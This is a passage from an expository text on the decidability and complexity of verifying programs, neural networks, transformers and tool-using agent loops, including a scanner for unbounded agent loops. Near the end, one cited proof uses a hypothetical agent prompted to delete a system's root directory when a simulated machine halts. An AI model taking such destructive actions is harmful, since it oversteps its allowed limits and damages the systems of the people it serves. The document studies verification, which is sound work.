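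Other differences were improvements. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in 1.4.0. For instance, the Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to build a project. Strict equivalence would have required the Rust version to keep any bug that affected results, so the goal was closer to conditional equivalence.

After the merge, the team also began *fuzzing* Bun's parsers around the clock. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it can't detect a plausible wrong answer without a correct one to compare it with.

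For a port, the original program can provide that answer. In October the team released a type checker for TypeScript that it had ported from Microsoft's version. The port passed all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that these tests "aren't enough" for such a complex program. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and ran both type checkers on them. Every error had to match in its file, line, column and error code. The comparison covers only those projects, but it can reveal differences that no test author thought to look for.

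## Neural networks as programs and what can be checked about them

A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on numbers that come from training, so we can learn little about what it does by reading its code. A *feed-forward network* passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer turns its input $x$ into $f(Ax + b)$, where training has set the weights $A$ and $b$, and $f$ is a simple function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, applied to each number separately. The code has no loop whose length depends on the input, so one pass always halts after a number of steps that we can calculate in advance, and we only need to check whether the output is right.

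*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks with the same layout, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. In one, all the weights are 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger input. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, which suggests that it computes roughly the same function, but it returns about 1,078 for 1,000 and 0.

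### What to ask about a single pass

Some properties of neural networks can be stated exactly, even though nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog". An image classifier is *robust* around a picture if no change below a certain size alters the label. A network that decides on loans is fair in one sense if two applicants who differ only in gender always get the same answer. Checking this requires comparing two runs of the same network, much as a product program compares two programs.

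Bollig writes such properties in a logic that allows sums, multiples by fixed numbers, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", along with the statement "network N turns x into y". If the networks use only ReLU units, an algorithm can decide every statement in this logic. The proof replaces each unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with the formula

$$(z \le 0 \text{ and } y = 0)\quad\text{or}\quad(z > 0 \text{ and } y = z).$$

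What remains is a statement about real numbers and addition, and such statements have a decision procedure.

### Each ReLU unit is a case split

The "or" in this formula makes verification slow. Suppose linear inequalities describe a range of inputs and a set of bad outputs, and we want to know whether any input in the range produces a bad output. If we fix which units are on ($z > 0$) and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether such an input exists. But a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ on/off combinations, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units.

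The problem belongs to *NP*, the class of problems for which every case with a yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here, the certificate is the list of units that are on. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning every other problem in NP can be quickly reduced to it. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, and few researchers expect one to exist.

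The proof that Bollig presents starts from a logic puzzle. We have a list of $k$ clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$" and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can evaluate this clause:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

The result is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not $X_1$", we write $1 - x_1$ in place of $x_1$. The sum of the results is the number of satisfied clauses, so we ask whether this sum can reach $k$.

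A network's inputs can be any real numbers, however, and setting two variables to ½ would satisfy the clause without making either of them true. The construction therefore adds an output for each variable:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) - \tfrac12.$$

This output is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes all these outputs 0 and the sum equal to $k$.

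Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. A single bad input proves that a violation exists, but no known type of certificate is short for every correct network. Without ReLU units, both problems can be solved in polynomial time by linear programming.

### Equivalence of two networks

These formulas both compute the larger of two numbers:

$$N_1(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b, \qquad N_2(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + a.$$

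If a is at least b, the first gives (a − b) + b = a, and the second gives 0 + a = a. If b is larger, both give b. These two cases cover every pair of real numbers, which no amount of testing could do.

Now suppose someone adds a unit to the first network:

$$N_3(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1000).$$

$N_3$ agrees with $N_2$ whenever a is at most 1,000, so even a million tests in that range would find no difference. For a = 1,001 and b = 0, $N_2$ returns 1,001 and $N_3$ returns 1,002. A verifier finds such an input once it checks the case where the new unit is on, because the outputs then differ by a − 1,000. It can also prove the narrower claim that the networks agree for all a up to 1,000, which is enough if the surrounding program never supplies a larger number.

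Anyone who knows the weights can also choose a set of tests that settles whether the networks are equivalent. The lines a = b and a = 1000 divide the plane into four regions, and both networks are linear in each. A linear function of two variables is determined by its values at three points that don't lie on a line, so twelve well-chosen tests are enough. An algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of tests for ReLU networks, but not for arbitrary programs that always halt. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

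Equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. We can state that two networks differ as "some input gives different outputs", which is a question in NP. To show that it is as hard as any other, we can reuse the puzzle, assuming that each clause has three different variables. Let $S$ be the number of satisfied clauses as the network computes it, and let $d_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can also compute. Then consider the network

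$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(S - k + \tfrac12 - k\sum_i d_i\Bigr).$$

If the puzzle has a solution, the network outputs ½ at that solution. If it has none, $S$ is at most $k-1$ whenever every input is 0 or 1. Moving away from such a point can raise $S$ by at most $k$ times the total distance moved, and the last term cancels this increase, so the output is 0 everywhere. The puzzle therefore has no solution exactly when the network is equivalent to one that always returns 0.

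For a classifier, exact equality is usually stricter than necessary. Bollig suggests requiring only that two networks choose the same label for every input in a given set. A small network that passes this check against a large one can safely replace the large one on those inputs.

### How large a network tools can handle

A verifier can perform better on a particular network than its worst case suggests. Before splitting a unit into cases, verifiers calculate bounds on its input. If a lies between 0 and 10 and b between 20 and 30, then a − b is always negative, so the unit ReLU(a − b) always outputs 0 and needs no split. A narrower range of inputs leaves fewer units to split, so a large network with a narrow range can be easier to verify than a small one with a wide range.

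VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, has included networks of very different sizes. The ACAS Xu networks, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, are among the smaller ones, with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. In 2022 the organisers added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image. For comparison, the language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

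In the VGG-16 tasks, a proof of robustness covers only one picture and the changes allowed to it, so it doesn't verify the classifier as a whole. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right.

### Sigmoid networks and an open problem

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1+e^z)$ or the hyperbolic tangent. A finite list of linear cases can't describe these exactly. We can write $y = \sigma(z)$ as $y(1+e^z) = e^z$, so a statement about a sigmoid network becomes a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all such statements, and nobody knows. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true.

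The translation also works in the other direction. Bollig considers networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a unit that computes $\ln(1+z)$ for positive $z$. For any r between 0 and 1,

$$\ln r = \sigma^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \ln(1+r),$$

so statements about these units can express logarithms. From logarithms we get exponentials, and then multiplication, because $rs = e^{\ln r + \ln s}$ for positive numbers. A decision procedure for the full logic of such networks would therefore answer Tarski's question. This equivalence concerns statements with any pattern of "for all" and "there exists", so it doesn't prove that a simple robustness question about a sigmoid network is equally hard.

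Tools avoid the problem by allowing a small error. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that if all variables have bounds, an algorithm can always establish either that no bad input exists or that one exists once we loosen the conditions by a chosen amount, such as 0.001. If that amount is small enough, the algorithm will confirm that a network has no bad inputs when it satisfies its specification with some margin, but a network that barely satisfies it may get a false alarm.

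### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All these decision procedures assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. When a = 1 and b = −100,000,000, a computer using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic evaluates $N_1$ by first calculating a − b, which should be 100,000,001. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the result rounds to 100,000,000, and adding b gives 0. The computer evaluates $N_2$ as ReLU(b − a) + a = 0 + 1, which is the correct maximum. So two networks that we proved equivalent over the real numbers differ in practice, and $N_1$ doesn't always compute the maximum.

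Such errors have undermined verification results. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to search for images that a verifier had certified as robust, even though a small change to the image altered the network's label when it ran on a computer. The verifier's method was complete for exact arithmetic, but neither the verifier nor the network used it.

In principle, a verifier could model every rounding step, but its answer would apply only to one order of operations, because floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) likewise notes that its theorems carry over to floating-point numbers only if the order of evaluation is fixed. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order after a software update. A more practical method is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding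 error, although the bound on that error can be very loose for a deep network.

### Feeding the output back

One pass through a neural network always halts, but a program can feed the network's output back in as its next input and repeat until some condition holds. Whether such a loop terminates is undecidable, even if the network uses only ReLU units.

The proof simulates a counter machine, which needs only two counters to imitate any program. The network stores each counter as a whole number and has one number for each state of the controller, which is 1 if the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. The difficult part is the test for zero. If q is such a state bit and c a counter, then

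$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q - c)$$

is 1 exactly when q = 1 and c = 0. If q is 0 or c is at least 1, the difference isn't positive, so the result is 0.

Take a machine that doubles c and puts the result in d. In state A, it halts if c is 0. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from c and goes to state B, where it adds 2 to d and returns to A. With H for the halting state and $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A - c)$, the updates are:

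$$
\begin{aligned}
A' &= B, & B' &= A - z, & H' &= H + z,\\
c' &= c - (A - z), & d' &= d + 2B.
\end{aligned}
$$

The quantity A − z is 1 when the machine is in state A and c is above zero, which is when it should subtract. Starting with c = 2, the run looks like this:

| Pass | A | B | H | c | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
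| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A single ReLU layer can carry out the whole step. The new values of A, B, H, c and d are never negative, so applying ReLU to them changes nothing. The layer can compute the next z directly from the old values, since

$$z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(A' - c') = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - c - z).$$

The same construction works for any two-counter machine. Each state that tests a counter gets its own zero-test unit, and each state's new bit is the sum of the bits and tests that lead to it. The weights stay small, and only the counters grow without limit. H eventually becomes 1 if and only if the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU layer and every starting point, whether applying the layer repeatedly ever switches a given unit on.

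This no longer works if the numbers have a fixed size. As Bergsträßer and colleagues note, a network that stores $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each between passes is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. Termination is then decidable, but at 16 bits each, the six numbers in the example would already give $2^{96}$ states. Rounding can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a counter that increases by 1 gets stuck there. A simulated machine that should count further before halting might run forever.

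### Recurrent networks that read text

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. When used as a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including an end marker. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities assigned to its symbols and the end marker. Although the network stops as soon as the string ends, questions about all possible strings can be undecidable.

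Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether two single-layer recurrent ReLU networks with rational weights give every string the same probability. No algorithm can decide whether the probabilities such a network gives to all finite strings add up to 1, either. The sum can be less than 1 if the network makes the end marker less and less likely as the text gets longer.

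*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves a similar result for a recurrent network and a probabilistic finite automaton, which chooses its next symbol at random based on its current state. The paper's automaton has one state and an alphabet with only the letter a. At each step it either writes another a or stops, each with probability ½, so a string of $n$ letters has probability $1/2^{n+1}$.

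The recurrent network simulates one step of a Turing machine for each letter it reads. While the machine runs, the network gives the letter a and the end marker probability ½ each. When the machine halts, a special unit switches from 0 to 1 and raises the probability of another a to ⅔. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton if and only if the Turing machine never halts. A second recurrent network can replace the automaton in this comparison, because Chen and colleagues describe a single-unit network that assigns exactly the probability $1/2^{n+1}$ to a string of n letters.

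It follows that no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata, since the distance would be 0 exactly when the two are equivalent. This limits attempts to explain a recurrent network by extracting an automaton from it, because no general method can measure exactly how closely the automaton matches the network.

Agreement on all strings of up to $m$ letters is decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that deciding it is *EXP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness depends on how we write $m$. In their construction, agreement up to $m$ letters means that the machine doesn't halt within $m$ steps, and a 21-digit number can stand for $10^{20}$ steps. If $m$ is 1,000 and the alphabet has one letter, we can try all 1,001 strings. With two letters, there are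 more than $10^{301}$ strings.

Two models are easier to compare if we allow a small difference between their probabilities. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the models differ by more than a tolerance $c$ on any string. It compares their probabilities for each string, in order of length, until each model's running total has reached $1-c$. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ in both models, so no later difference can exceed $c$. But we can't test in general whether a recurrent network's probabilities add up to 1.

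A small value of $c$ also doesn't guarantee that two models have similar output distributions. Two models could each spread their probability evenly over two million strings and have no string in common. No string's probability would differ between the models by more than one in two million, yet they would never produce the same text.

Unlimited precision can lead to undecidability, just as an unlimited counter can. In another proof, Bollig considers networks that give each string a score, and whose hidden state holds numbers between 0 and 1 with any number of digits. He shows that no algorithm can decide whether some string scores at least ½. The proof reduces Post's correspondence problem to this question, using the digits of fractions to compare the two words that a sequence of tiles spells.

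### Transformers

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process all the symbols of an input together. Each layer uses *attention*, in which every position scores each position it may use and combines information from them according to these scores. A common theoretical model uses *unique hard attention*, in which each position copies information only from the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Transformers in practice use *softmax attention*, in which each position takes a weighted average over all the positions it may use.

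Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention that accept or reject strings of any length. They prove that deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is *EXPSPACE-complete*, so it requires memory exponential in the size of the transformers. Deciding whether a single transformer accepts at least one string is also EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, both problems take doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$.

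These problems are so hard because a small transformer can check a very long record of a computation. Suppose the input numbers the cells of a table in binary, like this:

$$0000\,a\,\#\,0001\,b\,\#\,0010\,a\,\#\cdots\#\,1111\,b\,\#$$

At each # sign, attention can select the previous # sign, and the network can check that the binary number has increased by 1. If the input contains many such rows, attention can also find the most recent cell with the same number, which is the cell directly above in the table, and the network can check that the two cells fit together. If each row is one configuration of a Turing machine's tape, the transformer can verify that every row follows from the one before.

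With $N$ binary digits, a row has $2^N$ cells, but the transformer needs only polynomially many weights. It accepts some string if and only if the machine accepts using $2^N$ cells of tape. The shortest accepted string can be enormous. For $N = 10$, the tape has 1,024 cells, and a machine that counts through every pattern of 0s and 1s takes more than $10^{308}$ steps. A tester who tried only strings that fit in a computer's memory would conclude that the transformer rejects everything.

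An algorithm can still decide the question because each attention step copies the numbers from one position instead of adding up numbers from many, so every number fits in polynomially many bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate any such transformer into a formula of *linear temporal logic*, which describes the order of events in a sequence. The formula can be exponentially longer than the transformer, and checking whether any string satisfies it takes memory polynomial in the formula's length. We could also translate the transformer into a finite automaton and use the product construction, but the automaton might have doubly exponentially many states.

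The answer changes with the details of the model, as these results from Bergsträßer and colleagues and from earlier work they cite show:

| Kind of attention | Numbers | Deciding whether the transformer accepts any string |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | any fractions, or fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard, looking back, with ties going to the earliest position | any fractions, or fixed precision | at most nondeterministic exponential time |
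| A mixture of soft and hard | fixed precision | at least nondeterministic exponential time |
| Softmax, without position encodings | precision can grow without limit | undecidable |

If ties go to the earliest matching position instead of the latest, attention can no longer find the cell directly above in this way, so the network can't handle the long table. Softmax attention can average over $n$ positions, which gives fractions such as $3/n$. With enough precision, the network can compare how often different symbols occur. This lets it count, so the undecidability of counter machines becomes relevant again. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers with fixed precision can describe such long strings.

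All these results allow inputs of any length. A deployed language model has a maximum input length, so any question about a single pass is decidable in principle by checking every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols, there are $10^{5000}$ inputs of exactly 1,000 symbols, which is too many to check individually.

### Verifying transformer programs

Some researchers study a transformer through a short program that describes what it computes, rather than through its weights. One language for such programs is *C-RASP*, which can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets, then checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Theoretical and experimental evidence suggests that the tasks C-RASP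 can express match those that transformers can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones.

No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string. But Jiang, Hague and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for these programs, described in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026). It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, in which each count becomes a variable that the program updates at every step. Kind 2, an existing model checker, then tries either to prove that two programs accept the same strings or to find a string on which they differ.

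Jiang and colleagues used the verifier to search for smaller versions of given programs. A random search proposes a candidate, and if Kind 2 finds a string on which the candidate differs from the original, the search adds that string to its examples and continues. With a 300-second limit, the search found a verified equivalent program for 15 of 18 test languages. Total checking time in the successful cases was between 10 and 91 seconds.

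For the bracket language, the best program found using only labelled examples classified 99.5% of the unseen test strings correctly, so it still got some wrong. With counterexamples from Kind 2, the search took 21 rounds to find a program that was proved correct for strings of every length. In a second task, the search had to fit labelled examples without ever accepting a string that a given specification rejects. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

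The verifier checks C-RASP programs, not the weights of trained transformers. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models, so a proof about a program applies to a trained network only if someone also shows that the two behave alike.

### Certificates for learned controllers

Although termination is undecidable in general for networks applied repeatedly, we can prove it for many particular ones, as with ordinary programs. Control engineers do this for policies that steer physical systems. The policy maps the system's state to an action, a model of the physics gives the next state, and the process repeats.

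Suppose a cart is x metres from its dock, with x between −10 and 10, and a small network moves it by

$$u = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

This halves the distance at every step. To prove that the cart gets within 1 cm of the dock, we can use a second network, $V(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which computes the distance. While the cart is more than 0.01 metres away, V falls by more than 0.005 at each step, so the cart arrives in fewer than 2,000 steps, though it needs at most ten. V is a ranking function. Engineers use a similar measure, called a *Lyapunov function*, for systems that settle towards a target. To prove that a system never enters a dangerous state, they use a *barrier certificate*, which describes an invariant set of safe states.

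With the certificate, a verifier has to check only one step instead of endlessly many. It checks that V falls as claimed for every x in the range and that the cart never leaves the range. If the policy, the physical model and V all consist of ReLU units and linear formulas, this is the same kind of problem as verifying a single pass, so it is decidable. If the check fails, the cart may still reach the dock, and a different V might prove that it does.

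The result also depends on the physical model. If the floor can push the cart by up to 10 cm at each step, the new distance can be as much as half the old one plus 10 cm. V is then certain to fall only when the cart is more than 20 cm away. The proof that the cart gets within 1 cm no longer works, but we can still prove that it gets within 21 cm and stays there.

For harder systems, nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train one. In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together on problems such as balancing a pendulum upright. After each round of training, a solver searched the whole region for states where the function did not fall, and the training program added these states to its data. The process ended when the solver proved that no such states existed outside a small area around the target. Because the networks used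 tanh units, the researchers used a solver that allows a small error instead of an exact decision procedure.

If the disturbances are random, V may rise on an unlucky step. In 2022, Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger trained networks whose value falls on average by at least a fixed amount from every state outside the target region. If V can't go below zero, this proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1. Endless runs may still be possible, as with the loop that flips a coin until it lands heads.

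## Whether a tool-using agent loop stops

An agent loop works much like the controlled cart: a network picks an action, something outside the network responds, and the process repeats. For the cart, we had a model of the physics and a distance that fell at every step. An agent loop usually has no such measure, because it ends only when a language model returns a final answer. Here is a typical loop, with automatic retries and delegation to sub-agents:

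```
run(task):
    history := task
    loop:
        action := model(history)
        if action is a final answer: return it       (1)
        if action is a subtask:
            result := run(subtask)                   (2)
        else:
            repeat: result := call_tool(action)
            until result is not a timeout            (3)
        add action and result to history             (4)
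```

The numbers mark four things that can keep it running:

1. Model output. The model may never return a final answer.
2. Delegation. A sub-agent runs the same loop, and it can delegate too.
3. Retries. If a tool stays down, the inner loop never ends, and the program never calls the model again.
4. Tool errors. A message such as "order not found" goes into the history, and the model may respond by requesting the same call.

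If we assume nothing about the model, this loop can run forever, because it never exits if the model outputs another lookup request every time. It is harder to tell whether the loop stops with a particular model, prompt and set of tools.

### Two folders are enough

Suppose an agent can add a file to a folder, delete a file from it and test whether it is empty, and that it has two folders, c and d. The number of files in each folder is then a counter. The model only has to follow a table like this one, which puts twice as many files in d as there were in c:

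| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | test whether c is empty | final answer if it is, otherwise B |
| B | delete a file from c | C |
| C | add a file to d | D |
| D | add a file to d | A |

If c starts with two files and d with none, the agent stops after nine tool calls, with four files in d. The model's context needs to hold only the table, the current state and the latest result, so a short context window is enough for a run of any length.

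We can write any two-counter machine as such a table, and two-counter machines can simulate any program. So no algorithm can decide, for every table and every starting number of files, whether the loop stops. The proof works even if the model is just a lookup table.

Without the test for emptiness, the folders would form a Petri net, for which halting is decidable. But it's easy to provide the test by accident, for example with a delete tool that reports an error when the folder is empty.

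### A language model as the controller

A real language model can serve as the controller. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that stores strings under names. One entry holds the next prompt. On each pass, a short Python program fetches this prompt, inserts the symbol from the current cell of a simulated tape and calls the model. It then stores any assignments it finds in the model's output, such as a new symbol for the cell or a new prompt. The loop ends when the next prompt is the word "halt".

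Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. That gives 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 different prompts. He ran all 29 with the model's randomness turned off, and each output was correct. The loop never sends the model anything else, so these 29 tests prove that the simulation is correct for runs of any length, provided the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

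The proof also requires unlimited external memory. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model with a bounded context and no external memory is equivalent to a finite automaton. He calls the model's behaviour "brittle". Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from prompts that used "if, then, else" instead of "if, then".

One objection is that the Python program does part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the program. They added the model's output to the end of a long string while its context window moved along from the beginning, so the string acted as the memory. A universal machine in this setup needs 2,027 rules, and Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly with a single system prompt. People don't normally run language models this way, though, since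 the new text goes at the end of the whole string, which may be far from the window.

More recent work returns to agents with a separate memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't simulate every Turing machine, but that an agent built from such transformers can if it has a memory and simple tools. *Neural Paging* (2026) states explicitly that the memory must grow with the input.

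These results concern what someone can make a loop do. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw from them the stronger conclusion that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem. Their proof uses an agent whose prompt tells it to simulate a Turing machine and to delete the system's root directory if and only if the machine halts. No verifier can handle all such agents if they have unlimited memory and follow the prompt exactly.

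A deployed agent, however, has one model, one prompt and a few tools, and normally has no instructions to simulate a Turing machine. An agent that can't write outside its context window is a finite automaton whose inputs are messages and tool results. Even if an agent can write to external storage, its termination may still be easy to prove, just as many programs in a universal language obviously stop.

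### Loops that stop at random

Most agents sample the model's text at random, so a loop may have some chance of stopping at each turn. Suppose this chance is at least 0.2 on every turn, whatever has happened before. The probability that the loop is still running after $n$ turns is then at most $0.8^n$. The expected number of turns is the sum of these probabilities:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5.$$

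The loop therefore takes at most 5 turns on average, and the probability that it runs for more than 20 turns is at most $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%.

The chance of stopping could also fall as the run goes on, for example because a history full of failed lookups makes another lookup more likely. Suppose it is $1/(t+1)$ at turn $t$, so ½, then ⅓, then ¼. The probability of getting through the first $n$ turns is

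$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If an agent loop has probability $1/(n+1)$ of still running after $n$ turns, that probability approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the loop stops with probability 1. But the expected number of turns is $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, which is infinite. Half of all runs end on the first turn, but a few last long enough to make the average infinite.

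If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the probability of getting through $n$ turns is

$$\Bigl(1-\frac14\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac19\Bigr)\cdots\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\Bigr) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

which approaches ½. This loop has a chance of stopping on every turn, yet it runs forever half the time.

| Chance of stopping at turn $t$ | Still running after 20 turns | Still running after 1,000 turns | Expected turns |
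|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | about $10^{-95}$% | 5 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 4.8% | 0.1% | infinite |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 52.4% | 50.05% | infinite |

Logs of past runs can't easily establish which case applies. If the chance is 0.2, only about 115 of 10,000 runs pass turn 20, and probably none reaches turn 60, so the logs contain no evidence about later turns. The chance also has to hold in every situation, including when the order database is down.

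In theory, an agent loop that samples from a language model and does not delegate stops with probability 1, as long as every tool call ends. The model gives every text a probability above zero, including a final answer. A context window of fixed size has finitely many possible contents, so the chance of producing a final answer never falls below some minimum above zero. But if that minimum is $10^{-50}$, the guarantee has no practical value. It also fails for systems that discard unlikely words before sampling, because that can reduce the chance of a final answer to exactly zero.

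### Why random stopping is harder to decide

If an ordinary program halts on a given input, we can confirm it by running the program. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, proved that no search can confirm every case in which a program that tosses coins stops with probability 1 on a given input. Deciding whether it does is $\Pi_2$-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input.

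The reduction uses randomness to cover every input of an ordinary program Q. It builds a new program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, counts the tails and runs Q on that number. Every number has a positive probability, so the new program stops with probability 1 if and only if Q halts on every input. If Q runs forever on 7, for example, the new program runs forever with probability at least $1/2^8$.

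Requiring a finite expected running time leads to a different result. The reduction here builds a program whose expected running time is finite exactly when Q fails to halt on some input. The program runs Q on 0, then on 1, and so on, tossing a coin after each step to decide whether to continue. Whenever Q halts on an input, the program runs $2^x$ extra steps, where $x$ is the number of tosses so far. It reaches this point with probability $1/2^x$, so each such delay adds 1 to the expected running time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible delays, so the expected time is infinite. If Q fails to halt on some input, the program never moves on to the next one, so only finitely many delays are possible and the expected time is finite.

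| Question | On one given input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt? | $\Sigma_1$-complete | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Does a coin-tossing program stop with probability 1? | $\Pi_2$-complete | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Is its expected running time finite? | $\Sigma_2$-complete | $\Pi_3$-complete |

A $\Sigma_2$ statement has the form "there is an $a$ such that for all $b$", followed by a checkable condition. A $\Pi_3$ statement has another "for all" in front.

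It is easier to confirm the weaker claim that a program stops with a probability above 99%. If the claim is true, we can confirm it by following every sequence of coin tosses up to a certain length, adding up the probabilities of those on which the program stops, and increasing the length until the total exceeds 99%. Kaminski and Katoen show that lower bounds of this kind are semi-decidable but upper bounds are not. For a real agent, we would also need to know how likely each tool result is.

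### Finding loops without an effective bound

An *effective bound* is a limit on repetitions that the model cannot override and that covers the whole repeated path. Agent frameworks already offer limits, such as a maximum number of iterations in LangChain and a maximum number of turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may leave these limits out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. Their tool, IAL-Scan, searches Python code for the resulting "infinite agentic loops" without running it.

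IAL-Scan first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits in a project. The project's code often doesn't show which step follows which, because the agent framework connects them. For instance, a developer registers a tool in one file, and the framework runs it later when the model outputs a call to it. IAL-Scan uses rules for eight frameworks to add these missing connections to a graph of the program.

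It then looks for groups of steps that the program can repeat because it can get from any step in the group to any other. It keeps a group if the agent can reach it and if repeating it involves the model, tools or a growing history. For each group it keeps, it checks what controls the repetition and whether a limit covers it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a limit on an inner agent when an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

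One of the loops it found is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Nothing limits how often this happens, and the history grows each time. In another project, a loop runs a web search whenever the model requests one. Its `break` exits only the inner loop over the requested tools, so the outer loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting searches.

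The graph analysis found 340 candidate failures in 6,549 agent projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked harmless or bounded, leaving 74 reports. Two researchers read the code for each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Of these, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The six false alarms all had limits that were hard to see, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

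"Confirmed" here means that the researchers found no effective bound in the code, not that anyone saw the loop run forever. Many of these agents may nearly always stop.

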